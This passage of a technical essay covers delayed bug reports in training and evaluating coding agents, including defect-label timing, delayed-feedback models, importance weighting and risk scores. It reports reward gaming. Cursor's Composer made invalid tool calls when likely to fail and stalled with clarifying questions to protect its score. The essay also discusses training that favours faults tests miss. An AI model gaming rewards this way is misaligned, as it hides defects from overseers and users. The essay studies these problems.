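Test-based rewards meet the condition about T by design. Lags vary enormously, even within one project, so they probably vary between a single model's attempts too. It is less clear that late-failing code earns more reward. If a sound attempt and a quietly faulty one both pass every test, they earn the same reward, so training favours neither. Code that fails quietly gains an advantage only if something in the reward favours it, such as a test that checks whether the program finishes but not whether the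 total is right.

There is also good reason to expect early rewards to reduce late faults, because the carelessness that causes late faults often causes early ones too. For example, a model that learns from failing tests to handle missing values may also handle them in code that no test covers. Rewards for style and model-based graders could also counteract the quiet habit, as long as they detect it.

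Careless work and gamed work can produce the same fault. An agent is careless if it leaves out the conversion because nothing in its task or training drew attention to currencies. Its work is gamed if training has favoured behaviour that exploits how the scoring works, such as hiding an error from a check. The model doesn't have to intend this, because repeated updates can select for the behaviour. More tests with mixed currencies should reduce careless omissions, but a model that has learned to satisfy whatever the tests check may just move its faults to places the new tests don't reach. The same could happen if trainers used a learned defect predictor as the reward.

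### What the experiments show

No experiment seems to have tested the whole argument. A direct test would train copies of one model with reward windows of different lengths, let people use the code those copies write, and count the faults they find over the following months. Xia and Miller's finding that agent-written lines need about 49% more bug fixes can't replace such a test, because agents and people differ in much more than the timing of rewards.

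In the closest coding experiment, *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen models to repair small bugs and rewarded them only for passing tests. It then examined a habit that this reward doesn't measure by asking each model to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct.

| Model size (weights) | Correct programs left alone, before and after training | Correct programs broken, before and after training |
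|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
| 9 billion | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| 27 billion | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

All three models became more likely to rewrite correct code, although the training had never shown them a correct program. So rewarding a model for passing tests can encourage unrequested changes that the tests don't penalise. The smallest model's average edit also grew during training, from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. But the models broke fewer correct programs than before, which supports the hopeful view that learning from tests makes a model more careful in general. A program counted as broken only if it failed its own tests, so unnecessary rewrites could still contain faults that surface later, and nobody followed the code to check.

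Early evidence also helped reduce the unwanted habit of editing correct programs. When Zhan and colleagues added a reward for editing only the lines that needed it, the smallest model left 48.0% of the correct programs alone and repaired about as many faulty ones as it did when rewarded only for passing tests.

Outside coding, *RLHS* (2025) comes closer to testing the timing of feedback. The study trained AI consultants on evaluators' judgments, made either immediately or after the evaluators saw a simulation of what happened next. Consultants trained on the later judgments gave significantly more useful advice. This supports the idea that feedback given too early can teach the wrong thing. But evaluators can be won over by advice that merely sounds good, a weakness automated tests don't share, and the study simulated outcomes instead of waiting for real ones.

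Cursor's experience training Composer shows how readily a model adapts to gaps in its reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This may have happened because failed attempts with valid calls made valid calls less likely on those tasks, while discarded attempts had no effect, so invalid calls became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting examples with invalid calls as failures.

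In a subtler case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Asking is often right, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the drop and changed the reward.

This is evidence that a model's behaviour can change in response to whether and when its work is scored. It doesn't prove the argument about late failures, because Composer avoided writing risky code, whereas the argument is about writing code that fails after the reward has stopped. Cursor's own monitoring caught the clarifying questions, although Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, since people trying to get work done complain when a model cheats them. If Composer had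 instead begun to write more code whose defects took 90 days to detect, users would have had nothing to complain about for months, and Cursor's chart of editing rates would have looked normal.

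## Learning from labels that arrive months later

When the customer reports the invoice fault on 2 June, the agent's developers get a late label for a change that passed every test on 1 March. Algorithms that learn from such labels have existed for years, mostly in online advertising, where people may buy something weeks after clicking an ad. They work best if the system that made a choice is still in use when the result arrives, and if each result comes from a single choice. Neither is usually true of a coding agent. Late labels are therefore probably more useful for training its successors, or a model that grades their work, than for correcting the agent itself.

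### How long to wait before calling a change sound

Researchers who predict defects can learn from a bug report that a change is faulty, but they never get confirmation that a change is sound. They therefore rely on the waiting-time rule, which provisionally labels a change clean if no defect has been found in it after W days.

Waiting longer before labeling a change makes the label more likely to be correct, but also older by the time it can be used. The table applies the rule to the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, with a median lag of 90 days.

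| Waiting time W | Faulty changes labelled clean | Share of "clean" labels that are wrong | Five-hour training cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 95 | 9.5% | 33 |
| 30 days | 79 | 8.1% | 144 |
| 90 days | 50 | 5.3% | 432 |
| 180 days | 25 | 2.7% | 864 |
| 365 days | 6 | 0.7% | 1,752 |

According to *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects*, Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise for how long to wait before labeling a change clean in their ten projects. But with that wait, most of the faulty changes in six of the projects would at first be labeled clean.

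Old labels are a problem because the link between a change's features and its faults can shift, which researchers call concept drift. Sahar and colleagues cite a study of two projects in which defect predictors typically lost power after a year. Cabral and Minku, in *Towards Reliable Online Just-in-time Software Defect Prediction*, warn that late labels may make the harm from such shifts worse. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, tested the effect of late labels on nine data streams, none of them about software, and found that accuracy fell as the delay grew. They note that a label may already be wrong when it arrives. A bug report about the invoice change of 1 March stays correct, because that change will always have been faulty, but the conclusion that the agent's current changes are likely to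 have the same fault can go out of date.

A team can get labels earlier by asking people to check some of the changes. In *A Practical Human Labeling Method for Online Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Song, Minku and colleagues (2023) consider having developers inspect the changes most likely to be faulty, though inspectors miss faults too. Castellani and colleagues improved accuracy with less effort by guessing each missing label from similar cases, giving more weight to recent ones.

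### Learning before the waiting time is over

With W = 90, a change that has been clean for 89 days has no label, but a day later it is labeled sound. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, replaced this sudden switch with a gradual one. His model predicts whether an ad will lead to a purchase, which can happen up to a month later, but the same mathematics applies to defects.

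Let p be the probability that a change is faulty. If it is, let its lag follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the fault is still hidden after t days with probability exp(−λt). For a fault that came to light after d days, the change had to be faulty (probability p) and the lag had to be d (probability density λ × exp(−λd)). Multiplying the two and taking the logarithm gives

log p + log λ − λd

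A change that is still clean after e days is either sound, with probability 1 − p, or faulty but not yet found out, with probability p × exp(−λe). Only one of these can be true, so the probabilities add up, and the logarithm is

log(1 − p + p × exp(−λe))

The training algorithm adds up these terms over all changes and looks for the p and λ that maximize the sum. Both can depend on features of the change, such as the files it edits. The model can then learn, for example, that changes to payment code have more faults than other changes, or that their faults take longer to appear.

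Suppose p is 10% and the median lag is 90 days, so λ = ln 2 / 90, or about 0.0077 per day. The probability that a change is faulty after e clean days is

p × exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p × exp(−λe))

After a clean month this is 0.0794 / 0.9794, or 8.1%, slightly below the original 10%. After 180 clean days it is 0.025 / 0.925, or 2.7%. These match the error rates in the table above because they describe the same changes. The waiting-time rule treats all of those changes as sound, whereas Chapelle's model allows for some of them being defective.

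It does this by giving recent changes less weight. A change merged today doesn't affect the estimate of p. After 30 days with no defect found, it counts 19% as much toward lowering the estimate as a change known to be sound, and after 180 days, 73% as much. For security flaws, even a clean year is weak evidence that a change is sound. If 2% of changes contain a flaw and the average lag is 1,501 days, as in the large C and C++ programs, a clean year lowers the probability that a change contains a flaw from 2% to 1.6%.

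Chapelle's estimates are slow to compute. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) starts with a simpler model that ignores the delay, then corrects its estimates, which are too low. For a group of changes of the same age, the correction amounts to dividing the share of changes with a known fault by the share of faults that should be known by that age. If 5% of the changes have a known fault after 90 days, and half of all faults should be known by then, the estimate of p is 5% / 50% = 10%.

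Safari and colleagues list the assumptions behind the method, and several don't suit software. The method assumes that p stays the same over time, but an agent's p can change with every checkpoint. It assumes that a purchase can't be undone, whereas a team may discover that it traced a fault to the wrong change. It also assumes that almost all results arrive within a fixed window, which was 30 days in the advertising data they analysed, but some kernel bugs stayed hidden for 19 years.

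Another problem is that the exponential curve fits most security flaws well, but not the ordinary bugs in Cabral and colleagues' data. In Camel, half of the known defects were fixed within 29 days. An exponential curve with that median predicts that fewer than 2% would remain unfixed after 180 days, but a quarter took 266 days or longer. If 10% of Camel's changes were faulty, the model would put the probability of a fault at 0.15% for a change with no defect found in 180 days, when the true figure would be at least 2.7%.

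Developers can train separate models for short and long delays instead of relying on a single curve. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) does this for advertising, with some models for purchases on the first and second days and others for longer delays, such as days 8 to 30. For code, one model could learn from last week's crashes and another from faults that took a year to surface, though the second would still be learning from code that agents wrote a year earlier.

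Unlabelled changes also make it hard to measure how well a predictor works. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count each one by its predicted probability until the label arrives, so a change with an 8.1% fault probability counts as 0.081 of a faulty change. In some of their tests on real data, this gave the right recall but corrected precision only partly. They also point out that some labels never arrive. A bank, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. Similarly, customers will never test a change that a team refused to merge.

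### What delay costs a system that keeps making choices

A system that has to keep choosing while it waits will repeat some mistakes before hearing about the first one. Mathematicians study this with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its own pick. For example, a team might assign each task to one of three coding agents and later find out whether the change was faulty. The learner's regret after n choices is

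Rₙ = (total reward of the best single option) − (total reward earned)

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that how much delay harms learning depends on how predictable the options are. G is the largest number of choices awaiting a result at the same time. For a team that merges ten changes a day and labels each within 90 days, G is at most about 900.

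If each option's results are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, delay only adds to the regret:

Rₙ ≤ (regret bound without delay) + O(G)

The last term is at most a constant times G. After ten years and 36,500 changes, a one-time loss on the scale of 900 changes is small by comparison.

If the results can follow any pattern, even the worst possible one for the learner, delay multiplies the regret. Suppose f(n) is the most regret that a learner can have without delay. Then, with G now standing for its expected value,

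E[Rₙ] ≤ (G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

The proof uses many copies of the same learner. Each copy makes one choice and then waits for the result. If all copies are waiting, the algorithm creates a new one. With 900 results outstanding, it needs 901 copies, and each learns from only about one in 901 choices. A typical f grows with the square root of n, so the limit on regret becomes about 30 times higher. After ten years, the guarantee on the team's average regret would be no better than a learner without delay gets after about 40 choices. This is an upper limit, and Joulani and colleagues don't know whether any algorithm could do better when the learner sees only the results of its own choices.

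A team choosing between three fixed agents on a stable project is close to the favourable case. But if companies replace their agents every 90 days, each agent disappears at about the time its results come in. Neither bound helps then, because both compare the learner with an option that remains available throughout. The multiplied bound also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on which agent the team chooses. That assumption fails if one agent's faults cause crashes while another's go unnoticed, although the additive bound still applies.

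*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) builds a bandit model on Chapelle's framework, so the learner can account for purchases that haven't happened yet. A similar system could help a team choose between agents, but it wouldn't show what an agent did wrong.

### Reusing the work of an older model

Cursor's training formula averages over actions that the current model would take. Importance weighting allows trainers to use an older model's attempts instead, by multiplying each attempt's contribution by

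w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The weight is the probability that the new model would take the action, divided by the probability that the old one would. Suppose the old model left out the currency conversion in 40% of such tasks and the new one leaves it out in 10%. An old attempt without the conversion counts 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 times, and one with it counts 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 times. The weighted average differs only by chance from what the new model would have achieved on the same tasks.

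For importance weighting, the trainers need to have stored the old model's probabilities, or kept the model so that they can calculate them. The old model must also have had some chance of doing whatever the new one does. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a system that suggests past fixes to a coding agent. Its live version ranks the fixes by a fixed rule and logs a probability of 1 for the top fix and 0 for the others, so importance weighting can't use the log to estimate how well the other fixes would have worked. This is less of a problem for language models, because they normally pick their words partly at random.

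The bigger problem for coding agents is the length of their attempts. The weight of a whole attempt is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

If the old model chose between two options with equal probability at each step, and the new one prefers one of them by 55 to 45, each step multiplies an old attempt's weight by either 1.1 or 0.9. The average weight remains 1, but the average squared weight grows by 1% per step if the steps are independent. As a rule of thumb, the average squared weight is the number of old attempts that carry as much information as one new attempt.

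| Steps in the attempt | Average squared weight | Typical (median) weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | About 1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 145 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | About 21,000 | 0.007 |

With 1,000 steps, nearly all old attempts get a weight close to zero, and a few dominate the result by chance. The old model's long attempts can therefore be useless for training the new one, even if the two models differ only slightly at each step. Trainers can cap the weights, which makes the result less erratic but biases it towards the old model's behaviour. They can also weight single steps instead of whole attempts, but this ignores how earlier steps led the model into a different situation.

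Even perfect weights would correct only for the change of model, so code containing the 50 faults still hidden after 90 days would continue to count as good work.

### Which of a thousand steps was wrong?

Credit assignment means working out which action caused a result. For a late bug report, somebody has to trace the bug to a change, then find the decision that caused the bug. Even the best tools get the first step wrong about a fifth of the time on Linux.

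Suppose the agent took 1,000 steps on the invoice task, counting every file it read and every command it ran. It wrote the faulty line at step 640, but the mistake that led to it may have come at step 85, when the agent looked through the tests, saw only invoices in one currency and never checked how the rest of the program handles other currencies. A penalty at step 85 might teach the model to look more carefully, which would help with many other tasks, while a penalty at step 640 would discourage one particular line of code.

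GRPO avoids this question by giving every step in an attempt the same score. If three of 1,000 steps caused the fault, the other 997 get the same low score. Some of this error cancels out over several attempts at the same task, because harmless steps also occur in attempts that succeed. Late labels don't come in groups like this. The team merged only one version of the invoice change, so there is no second version to compare it with over the same 93 days.

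Later edits by other people make blame even harder to assign. Imagine that in March the program allowed only one currency per invoice, and a colleague removed this restriction in April without changing the agent's code. The customer would file the same report in June, the developer would fix the same line, and Git's blame feature would again attribute it to the agent. Yet the agent's code was correct when the team merged it. Training on this label would penalise the agent for failing to predict the colleague's change.

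Iscan gives uncertain links less weight. When a developer records a verified fix, the system looks for the earlier suggestion it belongs to. It assigns the link a confidence of 1 if there is an explicit identifier, 0.75 if there is a plausible match from a recent session, and 0 otherwise. It then multiplies the confidence by the reward, which is 1 if the suggestion led to the verified fix and −1 if it was wrong. Trainers could weight bug reports the same way, so a label from a tracing method that is right 80% of the time would get a weight of 0.8.

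Iscan's results don't show whether this helps. In a test with 200 cases, the system made the expected decision 80.0% of the time both with and without the learned part. The scores could hardly have differed, because the learned part ran in the background and didn't influence the suggestions. The task is also easier than judging a coding attempt, since each result comes from one suggestion rather than a thousand steps.

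### Training on logged feedback

In offline training, a model learns from stored attempts without producing new ones. The Qwen Team tried this in *The Verification Horizon*, using labelled conversations between engineers and a coding assistant, drawn from 125,528 sessions. A language model had assigned the labels, which were positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the words that supported each label and choose neutral when in doubt.

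The researchers compared three ways of training on these sessions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce everything the assistant wrote, including work that the user rejected. A reweighted version gives positive rounds a weight of 1.2, neutral ones 1.0 and negative ones 0.8. The third, Span-KTO, actively makes the model less likely to repeat rejected work. It starts by measuring how much more likely a stretch of text, or span, has become since training began:

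r = Σ [log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before the training, and the sum covers every token yₜ in the span. The method then compares r with a running average z over all spans. The quantity to minimise is

- −λ₊ × σ(β(r − z)) for a positive span
- −λ₋ × σ(−β(r − z)) for a negative span

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, while β and the two λs control how strongly feedback changes the model. Training raises r for work users liked and lowers it for work they rejected. Because σ levels off, a rejected span that has already become much less likely has little further effect on training. The model still learns to reproduce neutral rounds in the ordinary way.

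Span-KTO gave the best results on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 55% with reweighting. On Aone-bench, an internal Qwen benchmark, the share rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Its smallest advantage over reweighting was on OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow instructions. Span-KTO scored 67.4% there and reweighting scored 67.0%. The researchers compared the best checkpoint from each method, so all the scores may be slightly too high.

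In the reweighting experiments, removing the rejected work made the model worse. When rejected rounds had a weight of 0, the average score on three SWE-bench versions was 37.2%, compared with 41.8% when all rounds counted equally. A weight of 0.5 lowered the score further, to 35.1%, and only the mild reduction to 0.8 helped (44.4%). The Qwen Team's explanation is that rejected rounds still contain useful material. The same is probably true of the invoice attempt, in which most of the 1,000 steps were sensible. Developers might therefore lose more than they gain if they delete every attempt with a late bug report from their training data.

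Span-KTO would suit late labels in one important way, because it needs only a verdict on each span, without a second attempt for comparison. In March, the invoice change would probably have counted as neutral, and the model would have learned to reproduce it. In June, the developers could change the label to negative. But the method doesn't check whether the current model would still write such code, so some of the training could discourage habits the model has already lost. The Qwen Team also took its labels from users' next messages, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with defects found months later.

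### Correcting old attempts

A late bug report usually leads to a fix, which shows what the agent should have done. Developers could use it to produce a corrected attempt:

1. Restore the repository to its state on 1 March.
2. Give the current model the original task together with the June bug report.
3. Keep the attempts that pass the old tests and also handle an invoice in two currencies.
4. Train the model to produce these attempts from the original task alone, without the bug report.

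The current model writes the new attempts, so this method avoids the huge importance weights. Nobody has to find the one wrong step either, because the model learns from a complete attempt that works. However, the developers need a reliable check for the fault, and a model trained on one corrected invoice program may learn only to convert currencies in invoice programs.

Models already train on defects that were found late, because some of the bugs in tasks built from real pull requests had probably been in the code for months or years. But these tasks reward repairing a bug after someone has described it, so a model can become very good at adding a missing conversion on request and still leave it out of its own code.

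### Which model can still learn from the report

The case for updating the model that made the mistake is weak, because a model on Cursor's five-hour schedule could go through more than 400 updates before the invoice report arrived. Delay can do little harm when the options stay the same, as the additive bandit bound shows, so a company that kept one agent in service for years might do well to wait for bug reports. Cursor and the Qwen Team have trained models on real users' reactions, which came during the conversation or within about an hour. Their results support learning from real use in general, but they don't show that any laboratory trains on defects found months later. One could be doing so without publishing it.

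Teaching a successor is more promising. Span-KTO can use text that any model wrote, and corrected attempts can come from the successor itself. Both methods help only if the successor still tends to make the old mistake, which developers can check before training. They could give it the March task 20 times and count how often it leaves out the conversion. If it does so six times, the report is still relevant. If it never does, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, but other mistakes are probably more urgent to fix.

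Late labels may help a grader most, because a grader judges code, and a missing conversion is a fault no matter who wrote it. The label can therefore stay useful after the agent that wrote the code is no longer in use, although the grader would need new examples as later agents write code differently. A grader trained on the invoice report could lower the score of a similar change within minutes, even if the model that wrote the change didn't exist in March. Software researchers have trained predictors on late labels for years, mostly with human-written code.

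## Predicting late defects when the change is made

The customer's report of 2 June comes too late to stop the invoice change, but on 1 March the developers already had years of older bug reports. Just-in-time defect prediction uses such reports to estimate, as soon as somebody submits a change, how likely it is to be faulty. These estimates can help reviewers decide where to look first, although most of the changes they flag cause no known defect. Using the estimates as training rewards is riskier, because an agent may be able to lower its predicted risk without making fewer mistakes.

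### From old bug reports to a score

Older defect predictors rated whole files or releases. *KG-Commit* (2026) points out that this delayed feedback and left developers with a lot of code to inspect. A just-in-time predictor rates one change at a time. Building one takes four steps:

1. Describe each old change using only facts that were available on the day of the commit. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, follow earlier studies in using 14 measurements that Kamei and colleagues proposed, which cover the change's size, spread and purpose, the history of the files and the author's experience. Other models, according to *ReDef* (2025), also read the commit message and the code.
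2. Label each change as faulty or clean, usually with SZZ and a waiting time.
3. Fit a model that turns the facts into a probability.
4. Test the model on changes newer than those it learned from.

A common choice of model is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is a fact about the change, and training chooses the weights b that best fit the old labels. Suppose b₀ is −4, each edited file adds 0.5, and a file with an earlier bug adds another 1. The invoice change edits two files, one of which has had a bug before, so the sum is −4 + 1 + 1 = −2 and p is 12%. A change to a single file with no earlier bugs would score 3%. The invoice change correctly gets the higher score, although the calculation uses no information about currencies.

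Testing on changes newer than the training data matters because predictors lose accuracy as a project evolves. A random split would hide this loss by letting the model learn from changes made after the ones it is tested on.

Sorting the changes by date doesn't remove all hindsight, because a change can be labelled as flawed only after someone finds the flaw. Tran and colleagues used Linux commits from 2020 and 2021 so that people would have had about five years to find the security flaws in them. In the kernel records they examined, developers had fixed only 32% of flaws within a year. A team training a predictor at the end of 2021 would therefore have lacked most of the labels now available for those commits, and its predictor would probably have done worse.

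### How well the scores find security flaws

Tran and colleagues trained 840 predictors on Linux and OpenSSL, combining six types of model with 28 sets of labels and five random samples. As yes-or-no classifiers, the predictors were barely better than guessing. Those trained on the best sets of labels averaged about 0.05 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The task is hard because vulnerable commits are very rare. In the Linux training data with only the developers' own labels, they were 156 of about 77,000 commits, or 0.2%.

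Ranking commits by score worked better. With the best set of labels, reviewers who inspected the highest-scoring 5% to 20% of commits (11.5% on average) would find 39% of the known vulnerable ones, compared with 11.5% if they picked commits at random. Among 10,000 commits with 20 known flaws, they would find about eight flaws by inspecting 1,150 commits, or about one for every 150 commits inspected. Some of the apparent false alarms may contain flaws that nobody has found yet.

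The researchers also varied how they identified the security fixes from which they traced the vulnerable commits.

| Source of the fixes | Fixes in the OpenSSL data | Vulnerable commits found, both projects |
|---|---|---|
| Official vulnerability records | 114 | 38.2% |
| Records plus strict matching rules | 274 | 37.8% |
| Records plus a language model | 189 | 36.7% |
| Records plus a keyword search | 1,086 | 34.2% |

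The keyword search produced far more labels than the other methods but led to the worst predictors, so extra labels don't help if too many are wrong. The method for tracing a fix back to its cause mattered less. Predictors trained on labels from two versions of SZZ and a language model all found between 36% and 37% of the vulnerable commits. These methods often disagree about individual commits, but all the datasets kept the manually verified labels that were available, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of adding others to them. The language model's labels were slightly better for picking out the vulnerable lines within a commit.

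### Scores that hold back a release

The best-documented industrial system is Meta's Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used it during code freezes, periods such as holidays when the company restricts new changes to avoid outages. With the score, Meta could block only the riskiest changes instead of all of them.

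The score estimates the chance that a change will cause a severe incident. Experts at Meta trace each incident to its cause, so the labels avoid the errors of SZZ. The version in use at the time was a logistic regression on about a dozen measurements, including the number of files edited, whether those files had been involved in an earlier incident, and how many changes the author had made before. The researchers compared it with language models that read the title, the test plan and the code. They trained on changes from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, which included 305 incidents.

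| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught at random | Logistic regression | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The best model had to be trained on past changes and whether each had caused an incident. Without that training, it did worse than the regression. Even with it, blocking 10% of changes would have stopped about 18,100, of which 129 led to incidents, or one in 140. These figures come from replaying past data, so they don't show how many incidents Meta would have prevented. An author whose change was blocked could have waited until the freeze was over and merged the same faulty change.

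Meta now also uses the score to decide which AI-written changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which such a change must normally come from an approved source, avoid sensitive code, score below a risk limit and pass a language model's review. The limit admits the safest 50% of changes from sources with a good record and the safest 20% from others. The system had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those it reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

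Most of that difference could come from selection, since the system is designed to pick changes that were safe to begin with. In the 2023 test, the half of changes that the regression scored as riskier caused 84.6% of incidents and the safer half caused 15.4%, so the safer half had less than a fifth of the riskier half's incident rate without any automated review. Excluding sensitive code would widen the gap further. The result shows that Meta can identify a large group of low-risk changes, which is valuable when reviewers can't keep up, but not that human reviewers would have found nothing in them.

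Incident labels are accurate but scarce. At Amazon's Prime Video, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) started with 377 reports of incidents caused by changes and ended up with 149 commits it could reliably label as risky. The labels also exclude failures too small to count as incidents, which probably include a wrong total on one customer's invoice. Meta's definition of a good record has the same gap. For its coding agent's standard task types, the definition includes 60 days without an incident, which is long enough to reveal many outages but very few security flaws.

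Smaller teams can set up something similar with *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source risk scorer that runs on a single graphics card with 20 GB of memory. They would still need reliable labels from their own projects.

### Which agent-written code will change?

Most of these predictors were trained mainly on human-written code. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to predict what would happen to files that agents had changed. Their data covered 6,661 files from 155 projects, and developers modified about 80% of the files again before the end of 2025.

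A model that used the words in the code reached an AUC of 0.70, meaning it scored a randomly chosen modified file above a randomly chosen unmodified one 70% of the time. A much simpler model, which used only the file's size and the number of changes in the previous three months, reached 0.78. The code model also failed to identify which lines would change, and ranking the lines by length worked just as well.

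Predicting the time of the change was harder still. Rahman and colleagues divided it into four periods: within a day, within a week, within a month, and later. They measured the predictions by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts each period equally. The best models scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.25. A team therefore couldn't use these predictions to decide how long to watch a particular change before treating it as free of defects.

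A modified file isn't necessarily faulty. The simple model probably did well because files that people edited often in the spring are likely to need editing again in the summer. The test used projects left out of the models' training data but didn't separate older changes from newer ones, so it doesn't show how quickly the predictions go out of date.

File size and recent activity are useful for directing reviewers, and *KG-Commit* notes that several studies have questioned whether complex models are always necessary. But at Meta, a language model that read the code clearly beat the regression, so the code can add information when the labels are good. When an agent is trained on a predictor's score, it becomes important how much of the fault itself the predictor detects.

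### Estimating a late outcome from early signals

A company that trains coding agents may care less about any one change than about whether its new model will cause fewer late faults than the old one. The surrogate index, which Athey and colleagues developed for estimating long-term effects early, offers a way to find out without waiting a year. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method. Let Y be the late outcome, such as a fault discovered within a year. S stands for the early signals, such as test results and corrections in the first week, and X for the context, such as the project and the type of task. From old changes whose outcomes are known, the company estimates

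μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

μ is the average late outcome among old changes with early signals s and context x. The company then randomly assigns comparable tasks to the two models, calculates μ for each resulting change, and compares the models' average μ.

Suppose the only early signal is whether a developer had to correct a change in its first week. In the old data, 20% of corrected changes and 5% of the others later turn out to be faulty. Developers correct 50% of the old model's changes and 30% of the new model's.

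- Old model: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%
- New model: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

After one week, the company would estimate that the new model causes three fewer late faults per 100 changes. This depends on two assumptions besides the random assignment. Surrogacy means that, once S and X are known, it makes no further difference to Y which model wrote the change. Comparability means that the same S and X imply the same chance of a late fault in the new data as in the old. In symbols,

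Y ⊥ A | S, X  and  Y ⊥ G | S, X

where ⊥ means "is independent of", A is the model that wrote the change, and G indicates whether the change belongs to the old data or the new. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the method to price discounts. There, surrogacy means that a discount affects customers' long-term retention and spending only through early outcomes that the company measures, such as how much they read or watch.

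If the new model's uncorrected changes are faulty 10% of the time instead of 5%, its true rate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%, which is worse than the old model's even though the index predicted an improvement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a similar reversal, the surrogate paradox, in which an early measure improves while the long-term outcome gets worse. Measuring more early signals makes surrogacy more believable, because they can capture more of the new model's effects. But a hidden common cause of the early signals and the later outcome can still mislead the company. For example, a widely used part of a program may get more corrections in the first week and more bug reports later just because more people run it.

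The index also needs realistic probabilities, while a tool that ranks changes only needs the right order. Abreu and colleagues resampled their training data so that one change in six had caused an incident, compared with 0.23% in reality. Such resampling makes raw scores much too high. Multiplying a score's odds by the real odds divided by the training odds, or about 0.0023 / 0.2 = 0.0115, corrects it. A raw score of 50% then becomes 1.1%.

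### From human code to agent code, and from one model to the next

If a predictor was trained on changes written by people, its ratings of an agent's changes may not be comparable. Meta's regression, for example, used the number of earlier changes by the author as a sign of experience. An agent's account may have thousands of earlier changes even if the company replaced the model behind it last week. Reviews may also mean something different if reviewers read agents' code more or less carefully than people's code.

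Xia and Miller found more bug fixing in agent-written lines, whereas *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests contained a slightly lower share of bug-introducing commits than people's. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether agent and human changes with the same early signals fail equally often, which is what comparability depends on.

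Surrogacy has a similar problem if a company uses the index to compare agents with people. A developer who has talked to the accounting department may know that some customers pay in two currencies, which the agent doesn't know. Both could still write changes that pass the same tests and draw no comments in the first week, so the early signals wouldn't reflect a difference that matters months later.

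The shift from one model to the next may be smaller, especially after a minor update, but patterns learned from some agents don't always carry over to others. *Agent or Human?* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise commits written by agents. With a threshold chosen on other agents, one classifier recognised only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. This evidence is indirect because the classifier predicted authorship, not faults, but a fault predictor that relies on an agent's habits could fail in the same way.

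Surrogacy is most likely to fail if the new model's training rewarded the same early signals that the index uses, because such training may favour faults that take longer to notice. A first week without corrections would then not predict late defects as it did for the old model.

A company can check its index on past models. It could fit μ to the first model's changes, predict what share of the second model's changes would have a known fault after 90 days, and compare that with what people found. If the index predicted 5% and people found faults in 8%, with enough changes to rule out chance, then at least one assumption failed or people searched the second model's code harder. A good match would be reassuring about those two models, but a third could still behave differently.

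*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes learning from whole experiments instead of individual cases. It relates the early effects in past experiments to their late effects, which requires weaker versions of both assumptions. However, the method needs at least as many past experiments as early measurements, and typically many more. With seven daily measurements and one model comparison every three months, a company would need 21 months to run the minimum of seven experiments, plus the wait for the late results.

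Some companies estimate a long-term effect by multiplying an early effect by a conversion factor, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls an "autosurrogate". For coding agents, this could mean multiplying the number of faults found in the first week. If the median lag is 90 days, about 5% of faults are known after a week, so the factor is about 19. For a new model whose faults have a median lag of 180 days, the same factor would give only about half the true number.

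### When the score becomes the reward

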